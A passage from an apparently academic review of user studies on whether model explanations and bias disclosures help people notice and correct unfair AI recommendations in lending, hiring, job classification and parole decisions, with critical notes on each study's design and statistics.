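Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and they had to explain their thinking aloud, which probably made them read more carefully than usual. No one saw the model's predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the examples helped beyond the predictions alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) shows why such comparisons matter. Its reanalysis of an experiment on spotting deceptive texts found that similar examples reliably improved people's decisions, but so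 did highlighting words at random.

Results for examples were less encouraging in *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021), which tested four types of explanation on 782 people predicting whether defendants would reoffend. According to Chen and colleagues, examples did not improve decisions more than influence scores did. But Wang and Yin used only examples that the model had classified correctly, so participants never saw a misclassified one, the clearest warning that the model might be wrong.

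Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify birds in photographs. Examples made people more willing to follow the AI, including when it was wrong. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 49% of the time with examples and 33% with SHAP. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 79% of the time with examples and 89% with no explanation. Both differences were significant once Casolin and colleagues pooled the examples group with a group that saw both examples and SHAP. They deliberately left out the labels that Chen and colleagues showed.

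None of these three experiments measured whether people recognised discrimination. But some of Chen and colleagues' participants discounted a prediction when the model had given different predictions to examples of different genders. They were informally doing a flip test, though a less reliable one, because similar people may differ in more than gender. Showing examples who differ only in their group would make the comparison more precise, but, like the flip test, it would miss discrimination through a proxy.

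## Whether readers notice unfairness and correct it

A loan officer can notice that a model penalises a group and still follow its recommendations, or overturn its refusals without noticing the penalty. Dodge and colleagues mainly measured fairness ratings in their experiment. Because these ratings don't show what people would decide, later experiments have also measured decisions.

People can make decisions fairer without finding the model's mistakes. Model D refuses 30 members of group B, 20 of whom would repay. An officer who identified and approved those 20 would close the 50-point gap in approvals without making a mistake. An officer who approved 15 of the 30 at random would cut the gap to 12.5 points, but about five of the 15 would default. To tell the two officers apart, an experiment has to report whether people overturn wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

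### Loans judged with a model biased by gender or by college

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether borrowers on Prosper, a website for small loans, would repay on time. Prosper's records do not include gender, so the researchers assigned made-up genders such that about 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time. They then trained two versions of a logistic regression on these data. One used gender, and the other used the borrower's college, which was also made up. Some of the colleges were women's colleges, so college was a proxy for gender, as the north district is for group B.

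Each participant judged ten borrowers, five men and five women, with the help of the model's predictions. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the men and two of the women, so the ratio of its approval rates was 0.67. Some participants also saw an influence explanation with a bar for each feature. After the ten cases, everyone rated the statement "The AI system was fair across different genders" from 1 to 5. They then read some information about the model and judged ten more borrowers. There were two kinds of information:

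- The *bias disclosure* explained the 80% rule and gave the model's approval rates for men and women.
- The *correlation disclosure* showed how strongly each college was associated with women or men. Only some participants in the college version saw it.

In the table, "parity" is the approval rate for women divided by the rate for men in the participants' own decisions, so an increase towards 1 means more equal decisions. A dagger marks results that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

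| What changed | Fairness rating, gender version | Parity, gender version | Fairness rating, college version | Parity, college version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations added | −0.89† | −0.13† | +0.11 | −0.10† |
| Bias disclosure added, no explanations | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Both disclosures added, no explanations | – | – | −0.42† | +0.06 |
| Bias disclosure added to explanations | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43† | +0.10† |
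| Both disclosures added to explanations | – | – | −0.66† | +0.16† |
| Explanations and all disclosures, compared with neither | −1.01† | +0.01 | −0.46† | +0.03 |

Explanations helped people notice the bias when the model used gender. Their fairness ratings fell by almost a point, and the share who gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing with the model rose by 33 percentage points. When the model used the college, explanations had no significant effect on either measure.

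Yet explanations made people's decisions less equal. They lowered women's approval rate by 13 percentage points in the gender version and 7 points in the college version, while men's rate did not change significantly. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations helped people rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them. Participants' comments support this. One person who had seen the college's negative bar wrote that a borrower from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Without explanations, people relied on their own impressions of the colleges.

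In the college version, disclosure worked best when combined with explanations. A reader of model P's explanation has to know who lives in the north to recognise the penalty as a problem. The correlation disclosure gave participants the equivalent fact about the colleges, and the explanation showed which predictions the college had affected. Participants who received disclosure and explanations rated the model as less fair and approved 10 percentage points more women. Those who received both disclosures but no explanations also recognised the unfairness, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal, perhaps because they could not tell which predictions to overturn.

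Compared with people who had neither explanations nor disclosures, people who had both were better at recognising the bias but did not make significantly more equal decisions (last row of the table). The disclosures mostly undid the harm that the explanations had caused. A lender that already shows its staff explanations therefore has a reason to add disclosures, but this experiment gives no reason to introduce explanations to make decisions more equal.

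The effects of disclosure are also less certain than those of explanations. Every participant received some kind of disclosure before judging the second set of borrowers, and everyone had just answered a question about fairness between genders. That question, or practice, may have changed their decisions. Participants without explanations went through the same steps and changed their decisions less, which suggests that the question and practice were not the whole cause, but the study did not directly test the difference between the two groups.

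Whether the less equal decisions were worse depends on what the repayment labels represent. Explanations raised participants' accuracy by 4 percentage points in the gender version and 2 points in the college version. Accuracy rose because the researchers had made women less likely to repay on time in the data, so following the bias counted as accurate. If the labels represent past prejudice, as the researchers intended, the extra accuracy is worthless. If they represent real repayments, the results also illustrate Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity. The invented lending example has no such conflict, because removing the penalty makes the decisions both more equal and more accurate.

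People who generally trusted AI more were less likely to recognise the bias in the college version. Before any disclosure, their decisions were also less equal in both versions. Even an explicit warning did not persuade everyone, and one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

### Highlighted words and overturned recommendations

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested more directly whether explanations help people find a model's mistakes. They showed 600 people 14 short biographies and asked whether each described a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same 14 recommendations, but the explanations differed:

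- One group saw no explanation.
- A second group saw LIME highlights from a model that used only words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten".
- A third group saw LIME highlights from a model that used only words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband".

The recommendations were right for eight biographies and wrong for six. All six errors followed stereotypes, labelling three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

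Participants who saw gendered words highlighted gave an average fairness rating of 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.53 for those who saw job-related words highlighted, although the recommendations were identical. This effect, about 1.1 standard deviations, is large by the usual conventions. Participants who saw gendered words also overturned more recommendations (p = 0.005). Across both groups, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overturned 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest.

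Explanations did not make participants better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with explanations that used job-related words and 58.0% with explanations that used gendered words, and these differences were not statistically significant. People shown gendered words rejected more of the correct recommendations than people without explanations did (p = 0.012). They were more likely to overturn the label "teacher" for a woman, whether or not she was a teacher.

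The explanations nevertheless changed how errors were distributed between women and men. Without explanations, participants labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19.3 percentage points. Gendered highlights halved the gap to 9.7 points, partly by reducing errors about women and partly by increasing errors about men. Job-related highlights widened the gap, and participants who saw them corrected fewer of the model's stereotyped errors in which it labelled a male teacher as a professor (p = 0.011).

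The gap can easily shrink even if participants have no skill at spotting the model's errors. They saw four women professors, three of whom the model had labelled as teachers, and three men professors, all of whom it had labelled correctly. If people overturn an extra share $r$ of all recommendations, right and wrong alike, the error rate for the women falls by $(3r - r)/4 = 0.5r$ and the error rate for the men rises by $r$, so the gap shrinks by $1.5r$. Overturning just over six percentage points more of the recommendations in this way would halve the gap. It would lower accuracy by only about one point, because the model was wrong so often. With a model that was right nine times out of ten, the same increase would lower accuracy by about five points.

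Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that influence explanations are not a reliable way to improve outcome fairness. They also warn that a developer could exploit the effect they found by having software highlight only innocent-looking words, which would raise its fairness ratings and lead people to overturn fewer of its recommendations. People can also make the opposite mistake and judge a model unfair for using a sensitive feature that it needs to treat a disadvantaged group well. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people changed their minds about such features after learning that excluding them could make outcomes worse for marginalised groups.

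### Hiring recommendations with a hidden preference

In both of those experiments, some participants could see the model's use of gender in the explanation. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) studied explanations that left gender out. Participants acted as hiring managers and chose between two candidates 60 times: 20 times alone, 20 times with recommendations, and 20 times alone again. Each candidate had scores for experience, education, references and soft skills, and a photograph, which was the only thing that showed the candidate's gender.

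The recommendations came from a fixed rule, not a trained model. Of the 20 pairs in the middle phase, 14 consisted of a man and a woman. For these pairs, the rule always recommended the man to half of the participants and the woman to the other half. For pairs of the same gender, it recommended the candidate with the higher total score. Half of the participants also received a counterfactual explanation, such as "If candidate B's Education had been higher, I would have recommended candidate B."

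These explanations could not reveal the bias because they mentioned only qualifications. For pairs of a man and a woman, they were also false, because the rule ignored the scores in those pairs and no improvement in education would have changed the recommendation. An accurate counterfactual would have been "If candidate B had been a man, I would have recommended candidate B." The experiment therefore tests how people react to a misleading explanation, not whether an accurate one would expose discrimination.

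Participants followed about 70% of the recommendations when the candidates had comparable qualifications, and explanations made no significant difference (p = 0.12). Only 8 of the 294 participants whose data passed the quality checks mentioned any systematic bias. This number probably underestimates how many noticed it, because it comes from an optional question about whether they had noticed anything about the AI tool, and about a third of participants gave no observation. Still, the bias was detectable. The tool favoured the same gender in all 14 mixed-gender pairs, which would happen by chance only about once in 8,000 attempts. Participants had to keep count across cases to detect this, and explanations of individual decisions did not help them do that.

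Kuhl and Bush then compared the choices participants made on their own before and after seeing the recommendations. Participants who had seen no explanations shifted towards the gender the software had favoured, while those who had seen counterfactual explanations shifted away from it. The researchers suggest that the explanations provoked resistance, perhaps because participants were implicitly aware of the bias.

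That interpretation goes beyond the evidence. The analysis used only pairs of candidates with equal total scores, to exclude the effect of qualifications. This left 130 participants, with 31 to 37 in each of the four groups. The effect of the software's bias differed between people with and without explanations (p = 0.003), and this difference accounts for about 7% of the variation in the shifts. But the test does not show that either shift alone differed from zero. No group received unbiased recommendations, so we also can't tell how much people's choices would have drifted anyway. The reversal is interesting, but it needs a larger replication before anyone designs software around it.

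### How the display changes perceived bias

An accurate explanation can also fail because people find it hard to read. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) tested different displays on 818 people, about three-quarters of whom were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it. The model recommended loans based on age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex. It was severely biased, approving 24% of men but only 1.4% of women. Each participant saw seven scenarios. One showed a failed flip test, in which a man and a woman who differed only in sex received different recommendations.

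The first part of the study compared six displays. After each scenario, participants answered questions that tested their comprehension, trust and perception of bias. The table gives the average scores, which are on different scales:

| Display | Perceived bias | Comprehension | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP force plot (all influences along a single bar) | 15.0 | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| LIME bar chart | 14.2 | 41.2 | 50.2 |
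| ELI5 (a coloured table of influences) | 13.9 | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| SHAP waterfall plot (a stack of arrows) | 12.6 | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| Anchors (if-then rules) | 11.9 | 23.0 | 53.9 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles (graphs of how the output changes with each feature) | 10.5 | 23.9 | 58.3 |

People perceived more bias with the four displays that gave explicit influence scores than with the other two. They perceived the least with ceteris-paribus profiles, even though these contain the most direct evidence of direct discrimination. These graphs show what the model's output would be if only the applicant's sex changed, which is in effect a flip test. But participants had to work out the size of each influence from the graphs, and many evidently could not. Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to change a feature and rerun the model may be right for an auditor, but an untrained reader may need the result in a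 more obvious form.

Kaufman and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. They report the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

| Change | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit influence values to the ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a more complicated display for the same biased model | −0.27 | +0.20 |

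Explicit values had a small effect on perceived bias and a larger one on comprehension (d = 0.68). If the bias scores followed a bell curve, there would be about a 56% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the values perceived more bias than a randomly chosen person who did not, compared with 50% if the values had no effect.

Perceived bias was only weakly related to actual bias. The fairer model approved men and women at similar rates, but switching to it from the biased model changed perceptions only slightly more than redesigning the display did. A company could therefore make a biased model look fairer by adding graphs. Some participants also considered the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age, which suggests they reacted to the names of the features as well as to their influence.

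Participants' own interests seemed to matter more. People who thought the model would give them a loan, or would be right to refuse them one, perceived much less bias (d = −0.98). However, these opinions were not randomly assigned, and someone who already considers the model fair is more likely to think it would be right to refuse them.

The statistical evidence for the smaller effects is weaker than it appears. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for all the effects on perceived bias in the second table, but with about 75 people per group, an effect of 0.22 would normally give a p-value of about 0.18. The analysis probably counted each person's answers to the seven scenarios as separate observations, which would overstate the evidence. Participants also did not make loan decisions themselves, so the study can't show whether those who perceived more bias would have corrected it.

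### Experiments with professionals and newer tools

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals resist biased advice. They asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, regardless of whether the AI was biased. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but not bias based on nationality.

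EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the experiment for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment compared fair and biased recommendations rather than types of explanation, so it does not show whether a good explanation would have helped these professionals.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave people fairness metrics instead of explanations of individual decisions. They built a dashboard for software that suggests vacancies to job seekers, with 10,000 invented candidates and deliberate biases related to age, gender and language. For each group, the dashboard showed four metrics, including the gap in suggestion rates and the result of a flip test. Thirty-five human resources professionals and 35 job seekers used it to look for the group at the greatest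 disadvantage.

Most participants found the right group, and the professionals did no better than the job seekers. Only time spent on the task significantly predicted success. Participants could evidently find a bias without understanding the metrics very well, since their median score on a test of how well they understood the dashboard was only 39.6% beforehand and 43.2% afterwards. One reason may be that the dashboard's home page already listed the three groups with the worst scores, so part of the task was reading a ranking. Verheyden and colleagues recommend checking people's understanding before they use such a tool for higher-stakes decisions. They did not test whether participants could correct the bias.

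Daish and colleagues measured the parole decisions of 48 people without professional experience under three conditions: no help, AI recommendations, and AI recommendations plus a picture of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Each participant worked under all three conditions, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers used each real criminal history they took from the COMPAS data for Black and white men and women alike, so that no group had a worse record than another.

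Decisions made with the bias explanations were significantly fairer by both sex and ethnicity than decisions made without help, but only marginally fairer than decisions made with recommendations alone. Participants could not have used the bias figures to find a real bias in the AI, because the figures were randomly generated and the recommendations were balanced. The explanations concerned only ethnicity, yet decisions also became fairer by sex, which suggests that the balanced recommendations or a general reminder about bias caused most of the improvement.

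None of these experiments tested professional auditors. An auditor usually has more time than a loan officer, can examine thousands of decisions together, and may be able to rerun the model. The poor results for people who judged one case at a time are a reason to doubt that explanations will make everyday decision makers fairer, but they are weaker evidence about what an auditor could find with the same explanations.

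### Why the results conflict

Results conflict most obviously on explanations that reveal the use of gender. These explanations made decisions less equal in the loan experiment but made errors more equal in the biography experiment. In both tasks, overturning more recommendations narrows the gap between men and women, even if people choose which ones to overturn at random. The results differ because explanations made people accept more of the model's refusals of women in the loan experiment and overturn more of its recommendations in the biography experiment.

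The content of the explanations may account for this. In the loan experiment, gender was one of several bars, so participants could disapprove of its use and still agree with the prediction for other reasons. One participant accepted a prediction that a woman would repay late, explaining that the other negative features still supported it. In the biography experiment, the model with gendered explanations used no job-related words, so little else in the highlights could justify its recommendation. A real model would often use both gendered and job-related words, but Schoeffer and colleagues did not test that mixture.

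People's knowledge of the task may also matter. Most people have some idea of how a professor's biography differs from a teacher's, but few can predict repayment from the size of a loan and the borrower's occupation. Someone who can't judge a case independently has more reason to rely on the explanation. To separate this effect from that of the explanation's content, researchers could use the same task and vary only whether the explanation includes legitimate features alongside gender.

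In both experiments, explanations that did not visibly involve gender increased disparities. Explanations based on colleges made loan decisions less equal, and highlights of job-related words widened the gaps in errors about men and women. This is a problem for detecting indirect discrimination, because a proxy usually looks like an ordinary feature. An officer who sees a negative bar beside "north district" may conclude that people in the north are bad risks.

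Evidence about people's later decisions is also mixed. Kuhl and Bush found that people who had seen counterfactual explanations shifted away from the software's bias. Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang, Liang and Yin on bids for rental housing, in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they stopped getting the model's help. The tasks differed, and Kuhl and Bush's explanations gave false reasons, so both findings may be correct. But Kuhl and Bush's sample was small, so for now it would be unwise to assume that explanations protect people from adopting a model's bias.

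Estimates of how many people notice unfairness depend heavily on what they are asked. Only 8 of 294 people mentioned bias in answer to a general question, whereas most of the 70 dashboard users found the disadvantaged group when asked to look for it. A direct question also encourages people to suspect bias where there is little, as did some of the people who saw Kaufman and colleagues' fairer model. Experiments on detection should therefore include both fair and unfair models, as the test of saliency maps for face recognition did, so that researchers can count false alarms as well as correct detections.
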